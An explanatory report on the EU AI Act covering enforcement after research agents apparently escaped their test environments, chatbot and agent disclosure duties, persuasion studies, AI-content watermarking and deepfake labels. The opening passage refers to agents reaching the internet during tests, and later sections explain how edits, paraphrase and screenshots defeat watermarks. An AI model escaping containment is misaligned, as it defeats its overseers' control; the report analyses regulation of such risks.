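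A fine may not be the most useful result. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a company can answer an order to restrict a model by shutting it down and using another. Pandit wants regulators to focus on preventing the next incident, and suggests they could restrict a model's internet access until the company fixes its safety problems. The Commission could seek similar safeguards through binding commitments. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic might agree to have outsiders check their test environments, or to stop a test automatically when an agent reaches the internet.

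If the exemption does cover the tests, the Commission can still investigate OpenAI and Anthropic because both sell models in the EU. How a company contains its agents in tests is evidence of how well it manages the same risks in its products, so the Commission can keep asking questions as long as it needs the answers to judge whether the released models comply. It can also test those models itself and check whether the companies have kept their promises in the Code, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident. If OpenAI ever releases its research model, it will have to account for the risks the model showed in July.

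Other laws apply in any case. Article 2(8) requires research and testing to comply with the rest of EU law. In the United States, a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and the Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents from both companies on safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

### What a decision or ruling would settle

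Opening proceedings would settle very little, because the Commission would only be announcing that it had grounds to investigate. In a final decision against a company, the Commission would set out its reading of Article 2(8) in detail. The decision would bind only that company, but every other developer would have to take it into account. The company could then ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and either side could appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Such cases often take several years.

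Judges could decide whether an escape ends the research exemption, whether heavy internal use brings a model under the Act, and whether the duties in Article 55 begin before release. But if the Commission built its case on Opus 4.7 or Sol, they could stop at finding that the model was already on the market. That would be the safer case for the Commission to bring, but it would leave open whether the Act covers models like OpenAI's research model. Binding commitments would leave even more open, because they would end the case without a finding against the company. The EU's legislators could answer the question about escapes sooner by amending Article 2(8) to specify what happens when a model escapes from a test.

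## Telling people they are dealing with a chatbot or AI agent

Article 50(1) covers AI systems that interact directly with people. Providers must design these systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than their first interaction. The exemption for research and testing rarely matters here because the duty concerns products already in use.

### Which systems the rule covers

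The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list four elements, all of which a system must have to fall under Article 50(1).

| Element | Inside the rule | Outside the rule |
|---|---|---|
| It is an AI system | A chatbot built on a language model | An out-of-office email |
| It is meant to interact | A voice assistant that answers questions | A spam filter |
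| The interaction is direct | A helpdesk bot that replies to customers itself | AI that helps a human employee write replies |
| The interaction is with natural persons | A chatbot that advises patients | Two AI systems exchanging data in the background |

The interaction can be as short as one question and one answer, and the AI can start it, so the rule covers a bot that messages strangers on a social network. People who use a system at work also count as natural persons, so selling only to businesses doesn't exempt a provider. The rule doesn't cover translation tools, autocomplete and recommendation systems because people don't have an exchange with them.

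Companies are most likely to test the limits of what counts as direct interaction with AI. A shop might let AI answer 50 customers at once while one employee watches the screen and can step in. Those customers still need a notice. In the law firm Gleiss Lutz's interpretation, the duty depends on whether a human reviewed the specific reply and sent it as the customer's main contact. If the employee reads, corrects and sends each draft, the customer is dealing with a person who uses AI, and Article 50(1) does not apply.

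### What counts as telling people

The Act does not prescribe a format. The Commission expects one prominent notice before the first exchange to be enough in most cases. This could be a banner reading "You are interacting with an AI system" or a greeting that identifies the chatbot as AI. On the phone, the system must say at the start of the call that it is AI, and a tone alone is not enough. If children are likely to use the system, they must be able to understand the notice, even if the provider aims the system at adults.

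The Commission considers several common methods not enough on their own. Terms and conditions don't count, because users often don't read them. The word "assistant" is ambiguous, because a human can be an assistant too. An invisible watermark helps with the separate duty to mark AI-generated content, but the user can't see it. Customers can't tell from "Services on this website use AI" whether the helpdesk is one of those services, and "this system uses LLMs" means little to someone who has never heard of large language models.

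There is little public evidence of how the major chatbots have changed their notices since August. An earlier notice on ChatGPT's home page is a borderline case. In February 2026, the Milwaukee public radio station WUWM published a screenshot of the page, with a line at the bottom telling users that they accepted the terms by messaging ChatGPT, "an AI chatbot". The wording is clear, and users don't have to open another page to see it. But they could easily overlook it, and the Commission does not accept notices that are easy to miss. The screenshot predates the duty, so it is not evidence of a breach.

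The Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary for AI companions and other systems that may create emotional dependence, because a single notice is less useful to someone who has talked to the same companion for months. It takes the same view of systems that children or elderly people use, and of systems that give advice on money, law or health, where a misunderstanding could be harmful. It does not say how often the reminders should appear, but it warns that people stop noticing banners they see constantly.

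The system must disclose that it is an AI when someone asks or when the conversation suggests that the person is confused, even if it has already given notice. For example, if a user earnestly invites an AI companion to meet their parents at Christmas, the provider can't rely on a banner shown on the first day. The Commission makes no exception here for role play, so a companion playing a human character should probably say it is an AI when the user sincerely wants to know.

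### When the AI is obvious

A provider can leave out the notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission bases this test on the "average consumer" of EU consumer law. The provider first works out who is likely to use the system, including people outside its target market. It then considers what an average member of that audience would know and notice in the circumstances. The exception applies only if that person would have "almost no doubt left" that they were dealing with an AI. The provider must be able to demonstrate this, and can't do so just by showing that most people know chatbots exist.

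Suppose the Lyon firm sells a coding assistant only to software companies. The users are professional developers, who have no reason to think a human is typing the suggestions, so the firm doesn't need a notice. If it later offers a free version to anyone with an email address, the users will include schoolchildren and hobbyists, and the firm should add a notice. The assistant should also identify itself if it starts writing to volunteers on public software projects, because they did not choose to use it.

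The exception would not cover a railway company's helpdesk chat. If the company had the system built and runs it under its own name, it is the provider. Any passenger can use the chat, including children and people with little digital experience. Passengers are used to human helpdesk staff, and the chat might introduce itself as "Emma" beside a photograph of a woman. Some would assume that Emma is an employee, so the company needs a notice that the chat is an AI. If a human colleague takes over a complaint and the AI later returns, passengers must be able to tell which replies come from the AI.

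The Commission's examples do not fully fit its strict reading. It rules out the exception when vulnerable members of the public might find the AI less obvious, yet accepts it for AI in home appliances, which children and elderly people use every day. The best explanation is that people using an appliance do not expect to be dealing with a person. A robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal does need a notice, because its design makes people unsure what it is.

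Even when the AI is obvious, consumer law may require a company selling a chatbot subscription to disclose before the sale that AI provides the service. The Act also exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, such as an undercover AI agent. A police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must still disclose that it is AI.

### Agents that contact other people

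William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) calls the Commission's interpretation of Article 50(1) "decisively agentic". The Act never mentions AI agents, as William Fry pointed out when the Guidelines were still a draft. Under the final Guidelines, an agent must disclose both that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. A provider often can't know in advance whom its agent will contact. When it can't, it must design the agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person.

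Suppose Anna asks her agent to book a restaurant table by phone. When a waiter answers, the agent should start by saying it is an AI calling for Anna. The waiter counts as a natural person even though he is answering for a business. If he passes the phone to the manager, the agent should identify itself again, because this is its first contact with her. If the restaurant's own AI answers, Anna's agent may not be able to tell, so it should identify itself anyway. The provider is responsible for all this, so it should design the agent not to pose as Anna, even if she tells it to.

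The agent should also identify itself to Anna at key steps, such as when she authorises the booking and when it reports the result. That seems excessive for a dinner reservation. Reed Smith sees a tension between compliance and a good user experience, like the one under the GDPR. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) lists the guidance on agents among the main additions to the May draft, so companies had only about two weeks to prepare for the final wording.

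The requirement to name the person behind the agent is probably the easiest part to challenge in court, because Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. A restaurant needs a name for a booking, but someone whose agent rings pharmacies to ask about a medicine may have good reason to stay anonymous, which a human caller could do. A name given over the phone is also easy to fake. The Commission suggests that agents could carry digital credentials, for example in the EU's digital identity wallets, so that recipients can check whom they represent.

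### Notices about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

Article 50(3) requires deployers to tell people when they use AI on biometric data, such as facial expressions, to infer emotions or intentions or to sort people into categories such as age groups. A computer game that reads players' faces could show a pop-up before it starts, and a museum that estimates visitors' ages could put a sign at every entrance. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* gives another example, a wearable device that infers mood. The duty applies even if the deployer analyses a recording later, but some uses in detecting or investigating crime are exempt. Deployers need only disclose that the system is operating, although data protection law may require them to explain why. Giving notice does not make an unlawful use lawful, and the Act generally bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Other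 emotion recognition is high-risk, but the rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so until then this notice is one of the few protections the Act gives people whose emotions a system analyses.

### Complaints and enforcement since August

Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of Article 50 can complain to a market surveillance authority. This gives ordinary users a formal way to complain, which they lack for breaches of the rules on models. The AI Office would handle a complaint about ChatGPT, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its model. A national authority would normally handle a complaint about the railway company's Emma.

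Little is publicly known about how people have used this right since August, and in some places they may have had nowhere to complain. Denmark had not appointed a national supervisor when the duty began, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), so Danes had no national route for complaints. In Slovenia, the regulator AKOS has published an explanation of the duty for providers.

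### Whether knowing makes a difference

The Commission wants the notice to help people make informed decisions, avoid relying too heavily on AI and judge how much to trust it. Experiments suggest the notice does little to make AI less persuasive and may slightly weaken people's attachment to it.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a notice on 1,500 British adults in the last week of July, just before the duty began. Participants rated their support for a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI that argued for it, and then rated their support again. The researchers presented the chat as outreach from a campaign and divided participants at random into three groups:

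- With no notice, support rose by 12.6 points.
- With a card and a permanent banner labelling the chat as AI-generated, it rose by 13.1 points.
- With the same label and the chatbot's instructions, it rose by 6.3 points.

The experiment ruled out an effect of the label alone larger than 3.7 points in either direction. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it. The instructions revealed which position the chatbot would argue for, how it would argue, and that it was supposed to hide its aim. Participants saw all of this together, so the experiment can't show which part mattered most.

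The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of each group knew they had talked to an AI, and almost 30% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. This result casts some doubt on the Commission's insistence that chatbots open to the public are not obviously AI. However, people who take online surveys are probably more used to chatbots than the average railway passenger, and the result may not hold for a phone call in a convincing human voice.

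Correcting a false belief might not reduce persuasion much either. A 2025 study by Boissin and colleagues, cited by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, found that conversation was about equally persuasive whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human.

The evidence on warning people about an AI's aims is mixed. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Their belief fell by 9.1 points even when they knew the AI would try to persuade them. The study found no clear loss of effect from this knowledge, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a loss of up to 6 points. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a general warning before the conversation gave some protection. The British participants learned much more than either kind of warning is likely to convey,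 including that the chatbot was supposed to hide its aim, which may explain the large effect.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot covertly argued against participants' views on universal basic income. After eight weeks, their views had shifted by only 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. A persuasive conversation that people enter knowingly may therefore be a greater risk than months of subtle hints.

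People in one study felt somewhat less close to a conversation partner they thought was an AI. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), students in Germany exchanged increasingly personal answers with an unseen partner for about 15 minutes. The partner's answers came from either a language model or a real person, and the researchers sometimes lied about which. Among 334 participants, average closeness on a nine-step scale was 4.17 for those who thought their partner was human and 3.72 for those who thought it was an AI. Closeness still rose by about one point during the conversation in the second group.

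The experiment probably overstates the effect of a real notice, because the comparison group had been told that their partner was human. Without a notice, many people would guess that a chatbot is an AI. The participants were also 18 to 35 years old, and 15 minutes is too short to show how people respond to a companion chatbot over months. The researchers generated the AI's answers in February 2024 with PaLM 2, an older Google model.

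A chatbot's design can encourage attachment whether or not users know what it is. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that an AI that sought a relationship with users increased every measure of attachment over four weeks. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), researchers told all 2,400 participants in six countries that they were talking to a language model, but a more humanlike design still led people to see it as more human. Its effects on trust varied. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), participants rated AI-written relationship advice above human advice even when researchers swapped the authorship labels.

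Repeated reminders may even do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who argue that mandatory reminders are unlikely to protect people who knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation, and could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated. They present no experiment, but their argument applies to the companion apps for which the Commission wants reminders. Providers can choose the timing and wording, so they could avoid interrupting someone in a crisis, but they could not let the companion deny that it is an AI.

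Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that the law should also require persuasive chatbots to disclose what they are trying to do. A defender of Article 50(1) could reply that its purpose is informed choice, and that someone who knowingly hears an AI's evidence and changes their mind has not been wronged. People can also use the notice to end a conversation or ask for a human. The British experiment couldn't measure that, because participants had to complete at least two rounds of chat.

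That is a good defence of the notice, but the Commission also wants Article 50 to reduce manipulation on a large scale, and the experiments give little reason to expect that. The Commission's rule for agents goes a little further, because it would require a campaign's agent to name the campaign. But the chatbot still persuaded the British participants, who already knew that a campaign was behind it.

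Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest the EU's law on political advertising as a model because it requires adverts to name their sponsor and explain how they use any personal data for targeting. They acknowledge that a campaign could misstate its chatbot's purpose, so authorities would need a way to check. Disclosure could also discourage legitimate uses. Participants who saw the instructions judged the campaign's methods more harshly and supported stronger penalties against it, and a health ministry that used a chatbot to promote vaccination might face the same reaction.

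## Marking AI-generated content so that machines can detect it

Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. The mark must stay with the content because someone who comes across a chatbot's text or pictures elsewhere won't see a notice in the chat window. Providers' methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible, and providers can take into account the type of content, the costs and the state of the art. The mark can be invisible, because visible labels are a separate duty for deployers.

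### What must carry a mark

The software company is the provider of its legal assistant, so it must make sure that the assistant's output is marked. It can use a watermark that the Lyon firm has built into the model and rely on that firm's test results, but it remains responsible if the mark is missing.

The Act exempts AI systems from the marking requirement to the extent that they only assist with standard editing, or don't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. An app that corrects spelling or brightens a photograph doesn't have to mark the result, but one that adds a crowd to a photograph of an empty square must. The exemption for lawful crime detection applies here too, and the Transparency Guidelines exclude source code from the requirement.

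The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (the Transparency Code) adds an exception for very short text, currently defined as fewer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Most product reviews, comments and social media posts are shorter than that. Someone could use a chatbot to write 10,000 comments of 100 words each, and the Code would not require the chatbot's provider to mark any of them.

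The Code also explains the four requirements:

- Marks are effective if people can get the result of a check and understand it.
- They are reliable if the detector rarely makes mistakes on unaltered content, whatever its length or subject.
- They are robust if they survive ordinary handling, such as compression, cropping and screenshots, and hold up against deliberate attacks.
- They are interoperable if people can detect them without having to know which company's method produced them.

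The Code sets no minimum score for any of these. Until there are recognised benchmarks, signatories run their own tests, which authorities can review. Two companies with very different error rates could therefore both consider themselves compliant. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) compared the existing methods for text with the four requirements and found that none met them all. Providers can still comply, because the Act requires only what is technically feasible, but an authority will have to decide how far short of fully meeting the four requirements a provider can fall.

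### Two layers of marking

The Code requires at least two marks on images, audio and video, and on text in files such as PDFs. The first is signed metadata. The provider's software attaches a note to the file recording that AI generated or altered the content, and usually when it did so. The software also calculates a hash, a short code that depends on the exact contents of the file, and signs the note and the hash with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if someone has changed the content or the note.

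The main open standard for signed metadata is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Camera makers and photo-editing software use it too, so one free tool can check files from many sources. Signed metadata can hold detailed information and almost never produces a false alarm. The signature reveals tampering with the metadata but doesn't stop anyone from deleting it, and ordinary software often deletes it by accident.

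The second mark is a watermark. To watermark an image, software makes tiny changes to many pixels. People can't see the changes, but a detector can recognise them as a pattern. Google's SynthID is a well-known example. The pattern is part of the image itself, so it can survive when the metadata is lost. But it holds little information, the detector can make mistakes, and usually only the company that controls the watermark can provide the detector.

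A provider may use a single technique if it can prove that the technique works at least as well as the two together. One technique is also enough for certain physical products, such as a training simulator that can't export what it generates. Plain text needs only a watermark, because it has nowhere to store metadata. The Code's glossary defines plain text awkwardly, because it includes the text on a website but treats an HTML file as a container for text, although websites consist of HTML.

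Providers can also keep a record of their output and later check suspicious content against it. This might identify an image that has lost both marks, but the Code does not accept it as a substitute for them. Keeping the record also creates a privacy problem, especially for text, because the provider would be storing what people wrote with its chatbot.

### One image from generation to upload

Suppose a user asks the Lyon firm's chatbot for a realistic picture of a flooded railway station. The system embeds a watermark in the pixels, saves the picture as a JPEG and attaches the signed note. Any C2PA reader can then identify the file as AI-generated.

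The user sends the picture to a friend, who takes a screenshot. The phone makes a new file from what is on the screen, without the metadata. The watermark is still there because it is part of the picture. The friend crops the screenshot and uploads it to a social network, which shrinks and compresses it. Each step weakens the watermark, but it should remain detectable because signatories have to make their marks robust to these operations.

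The Lyon firm's detector should find the watermark, but a reader who doubts the picture has no way of knowing that it came from that firm. Software that checks for C2PA data will find nothing, and neither will another company's detector. The reader might take this as evidence that the station really flooded.

If the friend had uploaded the original file, the signed note might have survived, depending on the platform. The Code only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata. Most readers will never run a check, so the marks will help them mainly if platforms read them and display the result. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge told Politico that AI providers will need to work with platforms on this. He also pointed to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know it is AI-generated,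 which gives platforms a commercial reason not to tell them.

Some AI-generated images may lose every mark when someone takes a screenshot of them. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes watermarks for text and C2PA metadata for files such as PNGs and JPEGs, but no watermark in the pixels, and it lists screenshots among the ways a file can lose its mark. Anthropic has signed the Code, but if this description is complete, its marking does not seem to meet the Code's two-layer requirement for images.

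### Detection tools and removal tools

The Act requires output to be "detectable". Under the Code, this means providers must offer a way to detect it. Signatories can run an online detection service, release detection software, or publish a specification that lets others build a detector. They must give the public access to the detector if the content may reach the public. The detector's result must be easy to understand and, where possible, show whether it comes from metadata or a watermark.

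Detection must be free, except that a signatory with fewer than a million monthly users can charge a reasonable fee for very heavy use if its detector is expensive to run. Even then, it cannot charge authorities, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers or civil society groups. The service must delete uploaded content immediately after checking it. Users can also download a signed record of the result, which might help a newspaper show later what it checked and when. If a provider goes out of business, it must give its detector to the authorities so that they can still identify its old output.

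The European Commission maintains that the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act. This is convincing for the requirement to provide a detector, because a watermark that nobody outside the company can find is hardly detectable. It is less convincing for the requirement that the detector be free, because the Act does not mention free access. A company that hasn't signed the Code could therefore argue that a low-priced detector is enough.

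Signatories also promise not to sell, offer or advertise tools whose purpose is to get around the marks. A chatbot company that signs, for example, cannot sell a watermark remover as a premium feature. The promise does not cover an ordinary photo editor that loses metadata when it saves a file, because removing marks is not the editor's purpose. It also does little about independent sellers, which have no reason to sign the Code, and Article 50 has no matching ban.

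When a user uploads a marked picture for editing, the signatory's system must keep the existing metadata where technically feasible. Signatories must also forbid users from deliberately removing metadata, except for legitimate purposes such as security research. For open-source systems, a note in the documentation asking users not to remove it is enough.

### The interoperability deadline of 2 February 2027

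The reader with the flooded-station picture would have had to try one company's detector after another. That takes time and makes a false alarm more likely. If 20 companies each run a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human work, and their errors are independent, a human-written text has an 18% chance of being flagged at least once.

Signed metadata largely avoids this problem because C2PA is already a shared standard. For watermarks, the Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027, six months after the duty began, to make their detectors work together. They can agree on a standard way for a single tool to query every company's detector, mark content with a publicly readable signpost that identifies which detector to use, or form a group that runs a shared detector and is open to any other signatory. They can also use another solution if it works comparably well.

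A signpost would be most convenient for the reader, since software could go straight to the Lyon firm's detector. But it would have to survive the same screenshot and compression as the watermark, and a mark that everyone can read is easier for an attacker to find. The Code therefore requires signatories to ensure that their solution does not weaken other watermarks or create new risks of misuse.

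### How a text watermark works

Text has no pixels, so its watermark has to be in the choice of words. A language model writes one token at a time and often has several good candidates. After "The soup was", the candidates might be "hot", "salty" and "delicious", and the model normally picks one at random. With a watermark, the pick depends on a secret key and the previous few words instead. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether a text matches the choices the key would produce more often than it would by chance.

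According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024, and contains nothing about the user or the conversation. SynthID-Text belongs to a family of methods that goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

A simpler method shows the statistics behind detection. At each position, the key divides all possible tokens at random into two halves, and the model leans towards the favoured half when it has a real choice. A human writer doesn't know which tokens are favoured, so about half of the writer's tokens will be favoured by chance. Suppose that 60% are favoured in marked text. The detector counts the favoured tokens, g, in a text of T tokens and calculates:

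z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

The numerator is how many more favoured tokens there are than expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a random fluctuation. A high z means the surplus is unlikely to be a coincidence.

| Length in tokens | Favoured tokens expected in human text | Favoured tokens in marked text | z | Human texts that score as high by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
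| 200 | 100 | 120 | 2.8 | About 2 in 1,000 |
| 400 | 200 | 240 | 4.0 | About 3 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 600 | 6.3 | Fewer than 1 in a billion |

Detection is more reliable in longer texts because the surplus grows in proportion to the text's length, while random fluctuations grow only with its square root. False alarms are negligible at 1,000 tokens. At 200 tokens, they are rare for a single text but common enough to matter to anyone who checks thousands of texts.

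Detectors are also more likely to miss marked texts when the texts are short. The 60% is an average, so about half of marked 200-token texts will have fewer than 120 favoured tokens, and a detector with a threshold of 120 would miss them. If the company accepts false alarms on 1% of human texts, it can lower the threshold to 117. At that false alarm rate, the detector catches about 70% of marked texts at 200 tokens and about 95% at 400.

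The Code's 200-token threshold is roughly where a watermark starts to be useful. The Code's drafters say detection at that length has a basic level of reliability, and they expect the threshold to fall as methods improve. According to Uuk's summary, Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, gave Euractiv a different reason, that watermarking harms the quality of writing only in very short texts. The two reasons are connected, because a provider could make a 50-token text easier to detect by pushing the model harder towards the favoured words, but this would make the writing worse.

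Above the threshold, the evidence suggests that watermarking does not make text worse, although some critics argued that any influence on word choice must do so. Google DeepMind gave some Gemini users watermarked answers and found no statistically significant difference in how often users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In a controlled study, people who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, found no effect in its own tests.

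### How reliable detection is in practice

OpenAI has published some of the few measurements of a commercial text watermark, textGrain. The watermark was detectable in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones, with a target of 1% false alarms (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). These figures are close to those from the simple method. OpenAI reports that textGrain matched or outperformed the other methods it tested, including SynthID, but gives no figures for that comparison.

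Detection was substantially worse for mathematics, because a proof often allows only one correct next symbol and a watermark can't work where the model has no choice. In the simple method, if only half of the tokens involve a choice, the favoured share falls from 60% to 55%. The text then has to be four times as long to reach the same z, so 800 tokens of mathematics would give the same evidence as 200 tokens of ordinary prose. The same problem affects factual writing and computer code.

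Editing lowers detection more. OpenAI's detection rate fell to 17% when a quarter of the words had changed. Three-quarters of the text was still the model's, but the check on each token also depends on the few words before it. If it depends on two, a token still counts towards detection only when it and those two words are unchanged. After random changes to a quarter of the words, this is true of only about 42% of tokens, and the rest score like human writing.

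Paraphrasing and translation also weaken or remove the mark. The United Nations University cites research from 2025 in which targeted rewriting removed most of a text watermark while keeping the meaning. Text watermarks can therefore identify much of the text copied unchanged from a chatbot, but they work poorly when someone wants to hide its origin.

These error rates explain why the Code lets signatories restrict text detectors to experts such as authorities, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. Suppose a university checks 1,000 short exam answers, of which a marked model wrote 20. At OpenAI's rates for 200 tokens, the detector finds 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags about 10 of the other 980, so more than a third of its flags are wrong. Researchers can correct for such errors when estimating how common AI text is, but a teacher can't tell from a flag alone whether a particular student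 cheated.

The restriction is supposed to last only until text detectors improve. Until then, people accused of using AI can't run the check independently, and outsiders find it harder to verify what companies report about their own marks. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, criticised Anthropic in August for publishing no error rates, and Anthropic's help page still had none in early December.

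### Human text that AI has edited

Stan's main criticism was that Claude also marks text it has only proofread, which the Act exempts from marking. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises a similar concern for communications staff who use Claude to tidy up a press release they wrote themselves. A journalist might then think AI wrote it.

Light proofreading by Claude is unlikely to get plain text flagged. If Claude chooses 20 tokens in a 400-token press release, the simple method would add about two extra favoured tokens on average, giving a z-score of 0.2, which is well below any reasonable detection threshold. But if Claude translated a novelist's own chapter into English, the translation would carry a full watermark because Claude would have chosen every word. Anthropic acknowledges that detection can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text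 it heavily edited.

The concern is more serious for files because signed metadata, unlike a text watermark, doesn't get weaker when Claude changes less. On file types that Anthropic supports, the metadata records that Claude processed the file even if Claude only corrected one detail. Recording which operations the AI performed would help, but the Code only encourages providers to do this and doesn't require it.

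### Open-weight models

Most text watermarks are in the software that chooses each word, not in the model's weights, so someone who downloads the weights can run them with other software and leave the watermark out. Signed metadata has a similar problem. If the developer gave every user its private key, anyone could sign anything in the developer's name. The Code therefore relaxes the rules on protecting keys when a system runs on the user's own computer.

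A start-up that sells an image app based on an open-weight model must still add the marks itself. The Code encourages model developers to build in watermarks that such companies can use. But the Code can do little about an individual who runs a model without built-in watermarks at home, because no company controls the output.

*Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* recommends more research into watermarks built into the model itself, which would be harder to switch off. Until such methods work well, anyone planning a disinformation campaign can easily avoid marks. This is a strong objection to marking as a defence against deliberate deception, but a weaker one to marking in general, because many people use popular chatbots and image generators without wanting to hide it. Marks on that content still let platforms, search engines and researchers sort it automatically, though a missing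 mark is not evidence that a person made something.

### What the companies have deployed

Before the duty applied, *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38% of them.

Google has marked Gemini's text with its SynthID watermark since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. OpenAI adopted SynthID for images in May 2026, alongside C2PA metadata, and offers a public tool for checking images and audio.

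OpenAI announced its text watermark only on 5 October, eight weeks before the extra time for older systems ran out. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* described text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. OpenAI planned to add the watermark to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks, but didn't explain what made text eligible. It did not extend the watermark to other regions by default. Approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector.

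Businesses that use the OpenAI API can turn on the watermark for some models, but it is off by default. The duty to mark content falls on whoever sells the finished product, so a small company can break the law by leaving the watermark off. The software company with the legal assistant would be safer using a model that marks its text automatically.

Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide because it does not yet have a lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. Customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services also get watermarked text. A public tool checks files for Claude's metadata, while the text detector is in private preview for eligible organisations and some businesses.

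The EU rules have therefore changed what people outside Europe receive, at least from Anthropic. CEPA, a US think tank on European affairs, points out that the rules also cover text, while California's law requires large providers to embed information about origin only in images, video and audio.

### After the extra time ended on 2 December 2026

Since 2 December, the marking rule has also covered generative systems that were on the market before August. Anthropic, which had started with new models, now lists 19 Claude models with text watermarks, including several from before August. For six of the older ones, it warns that the mark may be unreliable when developers change certain settings. This could be a problem for a business that has built a product on one of those six, because it must make sure the product's output is marked whatever the settings.

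凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) reported that common EU standards for marking, and detailed rules on making detectors work together, were still in preparation. Until there are agreed benchmarks, a provider with a weak watermark can argue that nothing better was technically feasible. That argument won't help a provider that adds no marks, since C2PA is available and several companies already watermark text.

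No case over missing marks was publicly known by early December. Researchers could now repeat the 2025 audit of image generators fairly easily, because anyone can read C2PA metadata and some watermark detectors are public. To audit text generators, they would need the companies' permission to use their detectors.

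## Labelling deepfakes

Machine-readable marks help only people who run a check. Article 50(4) therefore separately requires deployers to tell the audience if they used AI to make or alter an image, recording or video that counts as a deepfake. They must do so no later than when each person first sees or hears it.

The provider's invisible mark does not satisfy this duty, because the final Transparency Guidelines (European Commission, 2026) require a label that people can see or hear without special tools or extra steps. It also makes practical sense for the duty to fall on the deployer. The Lyon firm marks every picture its chatbot makes, but only the bakery chain knows whether it will present one as a photograph of a real customer.

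### What counts as a deepfake

The Commission breaks the Act's definition into four criteria, and content must meet all of them:

1. It appreciably resembles its subject. The likeness must be strong but need not be perfect.
2. The subject exists, could plausibly exist or could plausibly have existed.
3. The subject is a person, object, place, entity or event. "Entity" here means an animal or another living thing.
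4. The content would falsely appear authentic or truthful to people in the foreseeable audience.

The European Commission's Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, presents the same test with only three criteria because it includes the list of subjects in the second.

The second criterion goes further than the wording of the Act, which refers to "existing" persons and things. On the Commission's reading, a photorealistic portrait of a woman who never lived can be a deepfake because such a woman could exist. The Commission reasons that plausible inventions can deceive people too. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026) pointed out that the draft covered such images even if no identifiable person's rights were at stake. An image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deepfake under either the Act's wording or the Commission's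 reading. A company facing a fine could argue that the Act covers only persons and things that actually exist, and the Court of Justice might agree.

For the fourth criterion, content is authentic if it came about the way it appears to have, and truthful if what it shows is correct. Content that fails either test meets the criterion. For example, a clip of a cloned newsreader reading accurate news is truthful but not authentic.

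The deployer must consider the whole context, including where the content will appear and what its audience expects. The test is based on the people likely to see the content, whereas the rule on obvious chatbots uses an average person. A video that children or elderly people are likely to see can be a deepfake if it would fool them, even if most adults would see through it. But the deployer does not have to plan for everyone who might eventually receive a copy. A company that shows a video only to paying subscribers can judge it by what those subscribers would believe.

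The duty to label a deepfake doesn't depend on the deployer's intentions. The Commission's examples include a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees on the year's results. The message isn't meant to deceive anyone, but employees could still believe that their boss recorded it.

### What changed after the May draft

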